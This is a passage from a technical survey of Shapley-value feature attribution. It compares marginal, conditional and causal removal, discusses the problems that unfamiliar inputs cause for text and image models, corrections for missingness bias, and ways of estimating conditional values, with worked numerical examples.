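Lasso tends to select only a few genes from a correlated group, so it can select a gene that is correlated with a true gene and miss the true one. Conditional removal shares credit across the group, so a gene that Lasso missed can still receive credit. An Elastic Net, which adds a penalty on squared coefficients, spreads the weight over correlated genes during training. Chen and colleagues found more true genes when they applied marginal removal to an Elastic Net than when they applied it to Lasso, and the results were about as good as those from conditional removal on the Lasso model. The preparatory calculation for conditional removal took six hours on a laptop, while tuning and fitting the Elastic Net took seconds.

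So even in the experiment that favours conditional removal, using a different model could achieve the same result as conditional removal. The experiment also shows why Dummy can be the wrong requirement for a scientist, who wants to learn about the cancer rather than whether one fitted Lasso model happened to keep a gene.

### Objections to both versions

Kumar and colleagues describe the choice as a catch-22. Marginal removal evaluates the model on unrealistic inputs, and conditional removal requires a further model of how the features are related. Under conditional removal, the result also depends on which features the analyst chooses to score.

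Suppose a model outputs 1 if two independent yes-or-no features, A and B, both equal 1, and 0 otherwise. Each feature equals 1 half the time. For the input (1, 1), A and B score 0.375 each under both marginal and conditional removal. An analyst then adds C, an exact copy of B that the model never reads. By Kumar and colleagues' formulas, the conditional score of A rises to 0.417, while B and C receive 0.167 each. A now seems two and a half times as important as B, and B and C together score less than B did alone. Under marginal removal, A and B keep their scores and C gets zero. If B were a sensitive feature and C an innocuous one, two fairness audits of the same model using conditional removal could produce different scores just because one included C.

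If unread features are left out, conditional scores may not add up across models. Sundararajan and Najmi add their model that outputs y² to one that outputs x, again for the rare input x = 5, y = 5. If they score each model only on the features it reads, y receives 22.5 from the y² model and nothing from the x model, but 13.25 from their sum. They present this as a failure of linearity, the property that a feature's scores from two models should add up to its score from their sum. The scores do add up if the analyst includes both features each time, since y then receives 11.25 from the y² model and 2 from the x model. Conditional scores are thus additive only if features can receive credit from models that never read them.

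Other objections from Kumar and colleagues apply even when the two removals agree. One concerns people who want a better outcome. Suppose a model has a single input and outputs

f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²

where x follows a standard normal distribution. The average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 receives an output of 2, so x scores +2. Since 1 is above the average x, this person might try to raise it further, but 1 is already the best possible value and any change lowers the output. The paper also cites a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP scores and still used them to decide whether a model was ready for deployment. It concludes that Shapley values are ill-suited as a general measure of feature importance.

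Chen and colleagues defend having two versions because each is meaningful in the right context. Sarpong and Commey likewise recommend marginal removal for debugging and conditional removal for measuring predictive importance under the observed data. This answers the catch-22, at least for analysts who know which question they are asking, but it doesn't help the person with x = 1, whose score is misleading under either removal.

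### Causal Shapley values

A third option gives an unread feature credit only if it affects, in the real world, something that the model reads. Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, define

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)]

The notation is the same as Janzing and colleagues', but here the intervention changes the world instead of the numbers entered into the model. Its effects can therefore spread to the other features before the model runs.

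Heskes and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts bike rentals from temperature without using the season. Suppose it adds 20 rentals for every degree above the yearly average of 10°C (these numbers are invented). Two days reach 13°C, one in winter, when 4°C is normal, and one in autumn, when 15°C is normal. The model predicts 60 rentals above average for both.

| Day | Feature | Marginal | Causal | Causal, season always first |
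|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | season | 0 | −60 | −120 |
| Winter | temperature | +60 | +120 | +180 |
| Autumn | season | 0 | +50 | +100 |
| Autumn | temperature | +60 | +10 | −40 |

Setting the season to winter lowers the expected temperature by 6 degrees and the expected rentals by 120. If the temperature is known, the season adds nothing, so its causal score is the average of −120 and 0, which is −60. The causal scores reflect that 13°C is warm for winter and cool for autumn. Marginal removal gives both days the same explanation because it counts only direct effects on the output.

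Conditional removal would give the same scores as the fourth column, because here the season causes the temperature. The two methods differ when the correlation arises in another way. Heskes and colleagues consider a model that predicts hours of sleep from sleep apnoea and ignores obesity. If obesity and apnoea affect each other, obesity receives causal credit. If a shared genetic predisposition causes both, changing a person's weight would not change their apnoea, and obesity receives no causal credit. Conditional removal gives obesity the same credit in both cases. To assign causal credit, the analyst needs a causal graph, a diagram of which features affect which. The analyst can't derive this graph from the correlations alone, because the two situations can produce identical data.

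The asymmetric Shapley values of Frye, Rowat and Feige require less causal knowledge. They keep conditional removal but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. For a census model, Frye, Rowat and Feige placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict marital status, occupation and working hours. *How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) uses asymmetric Shapley values to score genes.

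The ordering alone can also create differences in scores. Heskes and colleagues describe a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is present. When the output is 1, each feature scores 1/4. If the analyst declares that feature 1 comes before feature 2, the scores become 0 and 1/2, even if the causal link between them has zero strength. Asymmetric values with conditional removal still credit obesity when genes cause both conditions. Kumar and colleagues consider the scores' sensitivity to prior knowledge a serious limitation. Rozenfeld replies that methods without a causal graph also make causal assumptions, but less openly.

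### Does the purpose decide the matter?

Researchers have not settled on a default. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) describes the marginal view as dominant in recent work. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), from the same month, states that the conditional version "has become standard". Chen and colleagues' advice to choose by purpose would make a common default unnecessary, but it works only if the purpose determines a single removal rule.

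A feature the model never reads should sometimes receive credit, depending on what the user wants to know. An engineer who finds corrupted values in a column and wants to know whether they affected the outputs needs marginal removal, which gives no credit to a column the model never reads, since that column can't have affected them. A researcher who wants to know which measurements would help predict a disease has good reason to credit features that a particular fitted model doesn't use.

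Fairness is a harder case because both sides use it as their example. Sundararajan and Najmi worry that conditional removal will make a model look biased when it doesn't use the sensitive feature, and Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues worry that marginal removal will make a model look fair when it uses a proxy for that feature. An auditor could be asking whether the model reads the applicant's sex, which calls for marginal scores; whether knowing the applicant's sex helps predict the model's output, which calls for conditional scores; or whether sex affects the output through its influence on other features, such as occupation, which calls for causal scores. A model can pass one of these tests and fail another, so an auditor checking for fairness still has to decide which question matters.

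The same is true of helping a rejected loan applicant. Chen and colleagues treat this as a clear case for marginal removal. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a fixed baseline that matches the applicant on everything the applicant can't change, so that age, for example, receives no credit. An applicant who plans to change jobs needs to know what would happen once income and working hours changed too, which is a causal question.

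Saying that the answer depends on the purpose therefore moves the dispute to the choice of question. This is still useful, because a question that specifies what happens to the missing features also determines v(S), and people can then argue about whether it is the right question for the applicant or the auditor. The causal question also requires a causal graph. If nobody knows the graph, the analyst must either assume one or answer a different question from the one the applicant asked.

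## What happens when removal creates inputs unlike the training data?

Frye, Rowat and Feige noted that marginal removal can create a census record of a person who is both "never married" and a "husband". A fixed baseline does this to every never-married person when the relationship column is removed and the baseline person is a husband.

Such an input is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the inputs the model was trained on. Training doesn't directly constrain the model's outputs on these inputs, yet those outputs count fully towards the scores. The problem tends to grow with the number of features that depend on each other. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues trained a network on images of handwritten digits, where marginal removal replaces the removed pixels with pixels from another digit. The network could make sensible predictions from these mixtures only when most of the original image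 was kept, so the marginal scores came mainly from very large subsets of kept pixels.

### Three models with the same behaviour

Frye and colleagues give an exact argument for this worry. When features depend on each other, some expression involving them equals zero in every real row. For the earlier example of a feature and its copy, that expression is x1 − x2. A developer can add any multiple of such an expression to one of the model's inputs without changing any output on real data. Marginal removal creates rows where the expression is not zero, so the added term affects the scores.

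The table applies this to the copied feature, again for the input (1, 1). All three models output 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1), the only rows that occur. The Shapley value of feature 1 is listed first.

| Model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x2 | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| x1 + 10(x1 − x2) | 5.5 and −5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

No test on real data can distinguish these models, but their marginal scores are almost entirely different. This is why marginal scores can fail to reflect a model's reliance on a sensitive attribute, as they did for the census network described earlier. Conditional removal uses only outputs on real rows, so it must score these models alike.

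The three models still differ as programs. The third outputs 11 for the input (1, 0), which matters to an engineer who expects corrupted entries.

Frye and colleagues also tested how often marginal removal picks out the wrong features. They generated 10,000 rows with 20 features each. In 99% of the rows, every feature was a noisy reading of the same hidden value, 0 or 1. In the other 1%, the first five features followed the opposite value. An isolation forest, a standard algorithm for finding unusual rows, detected these outliers with perfect accuracy. An explanation counted as correct if the first five features received the five highest Shapley values. Marginal removal failed for a quarter of the outliers when there was very little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional removal failed far less often.

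The detector may have behaved correctly here, although the authors attribute the misleading scores to uncontrolled behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. A row that mixes readings of 0 and 1 is an outlier, and marginal removal often produces such rows. Subsets that exclude the first five features should look normal, but marginal removal fills in values that create new anomalies. It can therefore give misleading scores even for a model that handles unfamiliar inputs sensibly.

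Averages over a data set can go wrong in the same way. Frye and colleagues trained a network to classify abalone, a kind of sea snail, as young or old from eight physical measurements, most of them weights and lengths that rise and fall together. The averaged Shapley values should divide up the model's accuracy, but under marginal removal one measurement received a large negative share, as if it made the model less accurate. Under conditional removal all the shares were positive.

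### What an untrained output contributes

Text classifiers have a similar problem, since developers rarely train them on texts with words missing. Earlier researchers had complained that when accuracy falls after a removal, nobody can tell whether the missing information or the unfamiliar input caused the drop. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, find this argument too weak. They argue that the cause is clear for any one trained model, because replacing the features changed its output. If the input had been familiar, they note, "we would be talking about a different model".

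Hase and colleagues argue that people take an importance score to show how the model has learned to treat a feature as evidence. Such a score should depend on the training data and training procedure, not on the model's random initialisation or the designer's prior choices. Initialisation and prior choices matter more on out-of-distribution inputs, because the model had no similar data to learn from. They call the resulting scores "socially misaligned", a term from earlier work for explanations that communicate something other than what people expect from them.

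They illustrate this with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words from a dictionary. If the analyst removes a word by replacing it with the [MASK] token, every comparison uses the same output, f([MASK]), and the classifier never saw [MASK] while learning the task. Suppose it gives "superb" a 95% chance of being positive and "decent" 70%. If f([MASK]) happens to be 50%, the two words score +45 and +20 points. Another random seed could produce a classifier with identical outputs for every word in the dictionary but 80% for [MASK]. The scores would then be +15 and −10, and "decent" would count as negative evidence. (The percentages are invented.)

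The example is persuasive because the number has no basis in the data. Real texts are less extreme, since the remaining words still constrain the output. The experiments below give only indirect evidence of how much the seed matters for real texts, because they measure accuracy.

Hase and colleagues compared five replacement functions:

- Attention masking instructs the model to ignore the positions of the removed tokens.
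- The [MASK] token takes the place of each removed token.
- Deletion closes the gap and leaves a shorter text.
- A zero vector replaces the numbers that represent the token inside the model.
- Marginalisation averages the predictions over words that another language model proposes.

They trained ten copies each of two language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks: classifying the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) and judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another (SNLI). They then removed a random 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens. All five functions removed the same tokens, so the authors attributed differences in accuracy to how unfamiliar the altered texts were.

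Attention masking and the [MASK] token were the two best removal functions. On SNLI, the better of the two beat the third-best function by up to 1.6 points for BERT and 5.5 for RoBERTa. On SST-2, the margins were up to 2.4 and 4.7 points. With BERT on film reviews, the zero vector was up to 10.5 points worse than the [MASK] token, and marginalisation was often more than 10 points worse than the best function. Both models were originally trained to predict words hidden by mask tokens, which may partly explain the ranking.

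Accuracy is an imperfect measure of how closely an input resembles the training data. A [MASK] token shows where a word is missing and how long the text was, while deletion hides both, so the two removal methods don't withhold exactly the same information. A replacement word can also produce a fluent sentence with a different meaning. The prediction may then be wrong because the meaning changed, even if the new sentence resembles the training data.

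### Training the model on incomplete inputs

Hase and colleagues propose to make the altered inputs familiar. For every text in a training batch, their method adds a copy with the same label that keeps only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tokens. They call this Counterfactual Training. It cost an average of 0.7 points of accuracy on complete texts across six data sets. On incomplete texts, accuracy improved by up to 22.9 points, and the differences between replacement functions almost disappeared. (They left marginalisation out of this test because it was too expensive to use during training.)

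Counterfactual Training also affected how easily a search could find small sets of words that seemed to explain a prediction. Hase and colleagues tried random subsets of the words in each SNLI text and kept the one that best preserved the model's confidence. With ordinary models, the best subsets left the model about 1.5 points more confident, on average, than the complete text did. After Counterfactual Training, they left it about 15 points less confident. Hase and colleagues attribute the fact that ordinary models looked easier to explain to unfamiliar inputs, on which a search can more easily push the confidence to an extreme.

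One objection to retraining is that the scores then explain a different model. If a hospital already uses a classifier and wants to know why it flagged a patient last week, scores from a retrained version can't explain that decision, even if the two versions agree on nearly every complete text. Hase and colleagues' remark about "a different model" therefore applies to their remedy too. They can reply that the developer should deploy the retrained model, so that the scores describe the model in use. This distinguishes their method from proposals that train a second model only to evaluate explanations. Deploying the retrained model works for developers who plan ahead, but it doesn't help anyone who has to explain an existing model or one they can't retrain. Hase and colleagues also admit that their training may not completely remove the influence of the seed.

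Training on incomplete copies has a less obvious drawback. It moves the scores towards those of conditional removal, although its stated aim is only to make the inputs familiar. Because the copies keep the original labels, the model does best by estimating the probability of each label given the remaining words. For an accurate classifier, conditional removal computes the same probability.

### Measuring the shift in predictions

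Unfamiliar inputs can distort predictions at random or push them consistently towards one class. The second effect is called missingness bias. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain et al., 2022) studies it in images, where analysts often remove pixels by blacking them out. In an example from *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026), a model detects a tumour in a brain scan but predicts "healthy" when black squares cover other parts of the image, even though the tumour is still fully visible. An attribution method would then score the covered parts as evidence of a tumour.

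The usual measure compares how often the model predicts each class. Let p(c) be the share of complete inputs that the model assigns to class c, and q(c) the share after the analyst has removed features at random. The missingness bias is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of q from p, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions:

missingness bias = Σ q(c) · ln[ q(c) / p(c) ]

The sum runs over all classes. Suppose a model calls 50% of complete scans "healthy" and 50% "tumour", and these shares become 80% and 20% after removal. Then

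0.8 · ln(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 · ln(0.2 / 0.5) = 0.376 − 0.183 ≈ 0.19

The unit is the nat, which is used with natural logarithms. If the shares stay at 50% and 50%, the result is zero. The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping them here gives 0.22.

The measure uses only the overall share of each predicted class, so it would be zero for a model that changed half of its "healthy" predictions to "tumour" and an equal number from "tumour" to "healthy". It can also rise when a model responds sensibly to missing information. Suppose 60% of complete scans are predicted "healthy". If the analyst covers the entire image, the best guess for every scan is "healthy", and the measure rises to ln(1 / 0.6), or 0.51. A high value shows that the predicted classes have shifted, which may or may not be a fault.

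### Correcting the outputs of a frozen model

Researchers have mostly treated missingness bias as a flaw deep inside the model, to be fixed by retraining or a new architecture. Sridhar and colleagues test a much cheaper correction called MCal, which leaves the model frozen and changes only its outputs. A classifier first produces one number per class, called a logit, and then converts these numbers into probabilities. If z is the list of logits, MCal replaces it with

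R(z) = Wz + b

where W is a square table of weights and b a list of constants. For a question with four possible answers, this means 16 weights and 4 constants. To fit them, the analyst runs the model on complete inputs and on versions with features removed, and adjusts W and b so that the corrected output on the incomplete version predicts the class the model chose for the complete one. The fitting problem is convex, so it has no poor local solutions in which the procedure could get stuck. In the timing tests, fitting took at most five seconds.

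The bias usually grows as more features are removed, so Sridhar and colleagues recommend a separate correction for each removal rate. For language, they used ten rates, from 0% to 90% of the words. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small open-weight model from 2024, on two sets of medical exam questions, MedQA and MedMCQA, and replaced removed words with "UNKWORDS". They also ran tests on medical images and tables.

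Across these data sets, MCal often reduced missingness bias more than retraining the model on incomplete inputs. Retraining left a bias of 0.17 on MedQA and 0.15 on MedMCQA, not far below the value for a shift from 50/50 to 80/20 if the paper uses natural logarithms, but it reduced the bias to less than 0.001 on brain scans. Changing the replacement, which for language meant deleting the words instead of inserting the placeholder, had inconsistent effects. MCal did not lower the classifiers' accuracy on complete inputs.

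In the comparison with retraining, MCal had a specialised correction for each removal rate, while the retrained model had to handle all rates after training with half of the features removed. When Sridhar and colleagues used a single correction for all rates, MCal typically did worse than retraining, as the appendix reports. Its advantage may therefore come largely from matching the correction to how much of the input is missing.

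### Does the correction repair the explanation?

Less bias in the predicted classes doesn't guarantee better scores. In the simplest case, the correction can't even change their order. Take a model with two classes, measure its output in log odds, and apply one correction that multiplies the log odds by a positive number a and adds a constant c. The effect of adding feature i to a subset S becomes

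[a·v(S with i) + c] − [a·v(S) + c] = a·[v(S with i) − v(S)]

The constant cancels out, and every Shapley value is multiplied by the same a. The correction could bring the predicted classes from 80/20 back to 50/50 without changing the order of the features.

MCal can change the order of the features in other settings. With more than two classes, W can mix the logits of different classes. The constant also doesn't cancel when analysts score probabilities, as they often do. Separate corrections for each removal rate can multiply the effects by different amounts. Sridhar and colleagues report that after they corrected a model for brain scans, LIME and SHAP identified smaller sets of features that preserved the prediction. But MCal trains the correction to recover the original prediction from incomplete inputs, so it would tend to improve this result even for a mediocre ranking.

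Their evidence about explanations of text is a small case study with GPT-4o-mini. For one exam question about a drug's side effects, the correction raised the score of "hematuria" (blood in the urine), a typical sign of the drug's toxicity, and lowered that of "suprapubic", which only gives a location. The model might still have relied on "suprapubic", so scores that look better to a doctor may not be more faithful to the model. Sridhar and colleagues say that experts would have to check such examples and that the scores need further tests of faithfulness.

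The correction also changes what the scores explain, though less than retraining does, because they now describe the model together with W and b. They describe the system in use only if the developer deploys that combination, not if the analyst adds the correction just to compute the scores. Since W and b are fitted using the class that the model chose for the complete input, a corrected output estimates what the model would probably have predicted with nothing missing, which is again close to the question behind conditional removal.

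MCal is best understood as a correction for a consistent bias in the model's outputs. It can't restore information that the outputs have lost, so two incomplete texts that produce the same logits also receive the same corrected prediction. It also needs the logits, which companies that offer models online do not always provide.

### Compromises between marginal and conditional removal

Instead of changing the model, one can change the value function so that strange inputs count less. But the three models in the first table show that no rule can ignore impossible inputs, give zero to every feature the model does not read (the Dummy axiom), and divide the output completely. A rule that depends only on outputs on real data must give the same scores to the model that outputs x1 and the model that outputs x2, because they agree on real data. If the rule also satisfied the Dummy axiom, feature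 2 would score zero in the first model and feature 1 would score zero in the second, so both features would score zero in both models. This contradicts the requirement that the scores add up to 0.5, the difference between the output and the average output.

Yeh, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations*, multiply the output by the density p of the data, a measure of how common such an input is:

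v(S) = f(x_S, b_rest) · p(x_S, b_rest)

Yeh and colleagues' Joint Baseline Shapley replaces removed features with values from a fixed baseline b, then weights the model's output by the density of the resulting input. An impossible input has a density of zero, so the model's output on it has no effect. They prove that this is the only value function that satisfies a set of axioms about both the model and the data.

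One of those axioms requires a form of robustness. If the difference between two models' outputs, multiplied by the density, never exceeds a small number ε, then their values of v(S) may differ by at most a fixed multiple of ε. Where the density is 0.01, for example, two models' outputs can differ by 1 and still meet this condition for ε = 0.01. Marginal removal, fixed baselines, and conditional removal all violate the axiom. A conditional average divides by the density of the kept values, so when those values are rare, outputs on very unusual inputs can determine the whole average. Frye and colleagues' result is still correct for models that agree *exactly* on all real data, but it doesn't cover models that differ slightly on rare inputs.

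Yeh and colleagues used census data to compare two networks that made the same prediction for over 99% of test cases. The importance score for sex fell sharply from one network to the other under the fixed baseline and marginal removal. It fell by more than half under two estimates of conditional removal, and only slightly under Joint Baseline Shapley.

The price is that the scores no longer divide the model's output. They add up to

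f(x)·p(x) − f(b)·p(b)

Suppose the model gives an applicant with a density of 0.02 an 80% risk of default, and gives the baseline applicant, with a density of 0.1, a 50% risk. The scores then add up to 0.8 × 0.02 − 0.5 × 0.1 = −0.034. The total is negative even though the applicant's risk is higher than the baseline's, because the applicant's density is much lower.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, object that such scores explain the product of the model f and the density p, not the model itself. In their example, two independent features follow a standard normal distribution, and the model outputs exp(x1²/2). The density contains the factor exp(−x1²/2), which cancels the output, so the product depends only on x2. Feature 1 therefore scores zero, although it is the only feature the model uses. This example is contrived, but Yeh and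 colleagues' image test is consistent with the objection. When they deleted the highest-scoring pixels first, an ordinary fixed baseline lowered the model's output faster than Joint Baseline Shapley did. Joint Baseline Shapley was better only at lowering the product of output and density.

The method is at least fast. To estimate the density, Yeh and colleagues train a classifier to distinguish real inputs from artificial ones. Its output for an input indicates how common that input is relative to the artificial data. On part of the ImageNet image collection, training the classifier took 74 seconds, compared with 2,976 seconds to train a model that estimates conditional averages.

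Taufiq and colleagues propose a different compromise, ManifoldShap. The analyst chooses a region Z of plausible inputs and averages only over the draws that fall inside it:

v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S), X in Z]

ManifoldShap is marginal removal with the implausible draws discarded, provided the intervention acts only on the numbers that enter the program. For the 22-year-old loan applicant, the analyst draws years in work from all applicants and discards values such as 40. Conditional removal would also exclude 40 years, but it would weight the remaining values by how common they are among 22-year-olds, whereas ManifoldShap weights them by how common they are among applicants of all ages. ManifoldShap needs only a classifier to identify plausible inputs, so the analyst doesn't have to estimate a separate distribution for every subset of features.

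The model's outputs outside Z don't affect the scores, which still add up to f(x) minus the model's average output inside Z. However, ManifoldShap does not guarantee in general that a feature the model doesn't read scores zero. Taufiq and colleagues prove this guarantee for regions that limit each feature separately, such as ages from 18 to 90 and 0 to 50 years in work. But such a region still contains a 22-year-old with 40 years in work, and excluding this person requires limiting the two features jointly. In the example of the copied feature, a region with only the two real rows gives each feature 0.25, as conditional removal does. A region that also includes the impossible rows gives 0.5 and 0, the marginal scores.

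Taufiq and colleagues measured the trade-off in an experiment. Their model takes two features with a correlation of 0.85 and outputs the first, so the first should always have the larger score. Over 500 inputs, marginal removal never ranked the second feature higher. ManifoldShap did so for 4% of the inputs, the averaged version of Yeh and colleagues' method for about 20%, and conditional removal for more than 30%. They then changed the model's outputs only outside a region meant to contain 99.9% of the data. After this change, marginal removal ranked the second feature higher for more than half of the inputs, and ManifoldShap did so for about 10%.

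These figures favour ManifoldShap, but Taufiq and colleagues judge every method by its distance from the marginal scores of the original model. Someone who wanted conditional scores would not count the 30% as errors. The results also depend on the size of the region Z. A larger region brings the scores closer to those from marginal removal but lets in more unfamiliar inputs, while a smaller one discards more of the draws that the causal reading depends on. Taufiq and colleagues describe several ways to define the region, including a minimum density and a minimum share of the data, but do not settle how large it should be.

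## How is conditional removal computed?

Conditional removal requires estimating a separate conditional distribution for every subset of features except the empty and complete ones. With 20 features, that means 1,048,574 distributions. ManifoldShap does not require a separate estimate for each subset.

The exact matching described earlier finds few or no rows when many columns must match, even if no column is continuous. Suppose a table has 100,000 rows and 20 independent yes-or-no columns, each split evenly. About 98 rows match a given input on 10 columns, about 3 match on 15, and usually none match on 18 or more. Frye and colleagues could use matching for their survey on drug use only because it had ten yes-or-no features.

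Sampling the subsets reduces the number of estimates. Jullum and colleagues cite experiments in which drawing each subset together with its complement, and correcting the weights, matched the accuracy of standard Kernel SHAP with 5% to 50% of the subsets. But each sampled subset still needs an estimate of v(S), and there are two main ways to get one.

### Drawing the missing values

In the sampling route, the analyst estimates the distribution of the missing features given the kept ones, draws K sets of values from it, and averages the model's outputs:

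v(S) ≈ (1/K) · Σ f(x_S, draw k)

The methods differ in how they produce the draws. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* introduced three of the methods now in the *shapr* package.

**Weighted neighbours** does not require exact matches. It weights each row by its distance from the input on the kept features, using a bell curve so that closer rows count more. If age is the only kept feature and the curve has a width of one year, a row with the same age has a weight of 1, a row one year away 0.61, and a row two years away 0.14. The analyst combines the input's age with each row's remaining values and takes the weighted average of the model's outputs. A wider curve brings in more rows but preserves less of the dependence between features. If every row has equal weight, the result is marginal removal.

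**The Gaussian method** assumes that the features follow a joint normal distribution. The analyst estimates the means and covariances once, and standard formulas then give the conditional distribution for any subset. For a linear model, the conditional means are enough, but other models also need the conditional variances and covariances. Suppose the model outputs x2², both features are standard normal with a correlation of 0.8, and x1 is 2. The conditional mean of x2 is 1.6 and its variance is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36. The correct average output is 1.6² + 0.36 = 2.92, whereas entering 1.6 into the model gives 2.56.

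**The copula method** keeps each feature's own distribution, even if it is skewed, and assumes only that the dependence between features is Gaussian. It converts each value to a normal scale by rank, draws the missing values on that scale with the Gaussian formulas, and converts them back.

Other methods make no assumption about the shape of the distribution. One fits a decision tree for each subset, with the kept features as inputs and the missing ones as targets, and draws the missing values from training rows in the same leaf as the row being explained. Another trains a single generative network for all subsets. In the version by Frye and colleagues, an encoder maps a complete row to a distribution over a few numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the row from a sample of those numbers. They train a second encoder, which receives only the kept features, to approximate the first encoder's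 distribution. Decoding a sample from the second encoder produces a plausible complete row. For text, a masked language model can propose the missing words from the kept ones.

An analyst can reuse an estimated distribution for every model that works with the same data. But if the estimate is poor, the draws can be unrealistic, which is the problem conditional removal was meant to avoid.

### Learning the average directly

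The regression route doesn't produce any missing values. The analyst trains a second model, g, to predict the output of f from the kept features alone. This works because of a basic property of squared error. Let m be the conditional average E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] and c any guess at the output. Writing f(X) − c as (f(X) − m) + (m − c) and squaring gives

E[(f(X) − c)² | X_S = x_S] = E[(f(X) − m)² | X_S = x_S] + (m − c)²

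The cross term disappears because f(X) − m averages to zero. The first term on the right doesn't depend on the guess c, so the error is smallest when c = m. For example, if the model's outputs for three 22-year-olds are 30%, 40% and 50%, the best single guess is 40%. A regression that minimises squared error against f's outputs therefore estimates v(S).

The analyst can train a separate regression for each subset or a single surrogate for all of them. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* gives the surrogate two inputs per feature, its value (zero if missing) and a marker that distinguishes a missing feature from a real zero. Pairing every training row with every pattern of missing features turns 1,000 rows into 254,000 with 8 features and more than 65 million with 16.

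Frye and colleagues avoid this growth by drawing a random subset for each row during training. Their surrogate minimises

E[(f(X) − g(X_S))²]

where the average runs over both rows and subsets. Since the subsets are drawn independently of the rows, the derivation above applies to each subset separately, and a sufficiently flexible surrogate has the conditional average as its optimum for all of them. The independence matters. If high incomes were masked more often than low ones, the absence of an income would itself be informative, and the surrogate would learn a different average.

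This approach runs f only on real rows, so the surrogate's training never depends on how f behaves on impossible inputs. But each new model needs its own surrogate.

### Training on labels instead of outputs

Developers can also train a classifier on masked inputs with the true labels and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. For kept features x_S, the expected loss of predicted probabilities q is

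−Σ p(y | x_S) · ln q(y)

where the sum runs over the classes y. This equals a constant plus the KL divergence of q from p(y | x_S). The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the optimum is q(y) = p(y | x_S), the real probability of each label given the kept features.

As noted earlier, conditional removal gives the same p(y | x_S) if f outputs the true probabilities, so both kinds of training then have the same optimum. Otherwise they differ by the average error of f:

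p(y | x_S) − E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] = E[p(y | X) − f(X) | X_S = x_S]

Suppose 50% of 22-year-olds default, but the bank's model gives them an average risk of 40%. If age is the only feature kept, the surrogate should output 40%, and the classifier trained on labels should output 50%. An analyst looking for the bank model's mistakes needs the 40% figure, because using 50% would hide the model's underestimate.

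The difference comes from the target rather than the loss. Cross-entropy also has E[f(X) | X_S = x_S] as its optimum when the targets are f's output probabilities instead of the labels.

### A score that depends on two models

Both routes replace v(S) with an estimate, so a conditional score describes f together with a second model. Errors in the second model can change the score. In the earlier example of the copied feature, f outputs x1, x2 always equals x1, and the input is (1, 1), so the correct value of v is 1 for either feature alone.

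| Estimated v({1}) | Estimated v({2}) | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the second row, the copy is slightly unreliable because the estimated distribution gives x1 = 1 in only 80% of the draws when x2 = 1. In the third row, the estimated distribution has no dependence between x1 and x2, so the scores are the same as for marginal removal. The last row is for a regression that has learned nothing and predicts the average output for every incomplete input. Its scores are correct only because the two errors happen to cancel out.

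The scores add up to 0.5 in every row because v(N) and v(∅) don't come from the second model, so the correct total isn't evidence that the split is right. The standard deviations that *shapr* prints beside the scores aren't evidence of this either, because they measure only the uncertainty from sampling subsets.

Estimation also complicates the debate about unread features. Under marginal removal, a feature the model doesn't read scores exactly zero. Under conditional removal, a small score could mean that the feature is related to one the model reads, or that the second model picked up a chance pattern in its training data. The scores also depend on the data used to fit the second model. If a bank uses applicants from one city, where young people start work early, the same 22-year-old can receive different scores than with national data.

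### Measuring the error

The true v(S) is unknown for most real data, so researchers compare estimators by the average squared difference between the full output f(x) and the estimate of v(S). By the derivation above, this average equals the estimate's mean squared error plus a constant that is the same for every estimator. It can therefore rank estimators, but it usually can't show how close the best one is to the truth. It also measures error in v rather than in the scores, so it would penalise the regression in the table whose scores were accurate by luck. In simulations with known Shapley values, *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* found that ranking estimators by error in v and by error in the scores usually gave very similar results.

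On the drug survey, Frye and colleagues could calculate the constant, 0.0436, by matching rows. The error was 0.0441 for their surrogate, 0.0536 for their generative network and 0.0634 for marginal removal. The surrogate came very close to the best possible result, while the generative network removed only about half of marginal removal's excess error over the constant. The surrogate's lead in accuracy is unsurprising, because its training minimises this measure. The surrogate also needed about a tenth as many model evaluations for equally precise results, and its error varied less over ten training runs.

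The larger comparison has no such clear winner. The table shows the same kind of error for four data sets, and lower is better. The columns have different scales. The TabPFN row comes from *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models*, which used the same data and models.

| Estimator | Abalone (7 features) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Census (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
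| Marginal removal | 8.679 | 0.196 | 0.145 | 0.041 |
| Weighted neighbours | 1.540 | 0.143 | 0.088 | – |
| Gaussian | 1.349 | 0.127 | 0.118 | – |
| Copula | 1.223 | 0.127 | 0.107 | – |
| Tree for each subset | 1.393 | 0.158 | 0.102 | – |
| Generative network | 1.182 | 0.128 | 0.093 | 0.027 |
| Separate smooth regressions | 1.169 | 0.126 | 0.129 | 0.032 |
| Separate random forests | 1.239 | 0.143 | 0.071 | 0.027 |
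| Separate boosted trees | 1.190 | 0.135 | 0.082 | 0.026 |
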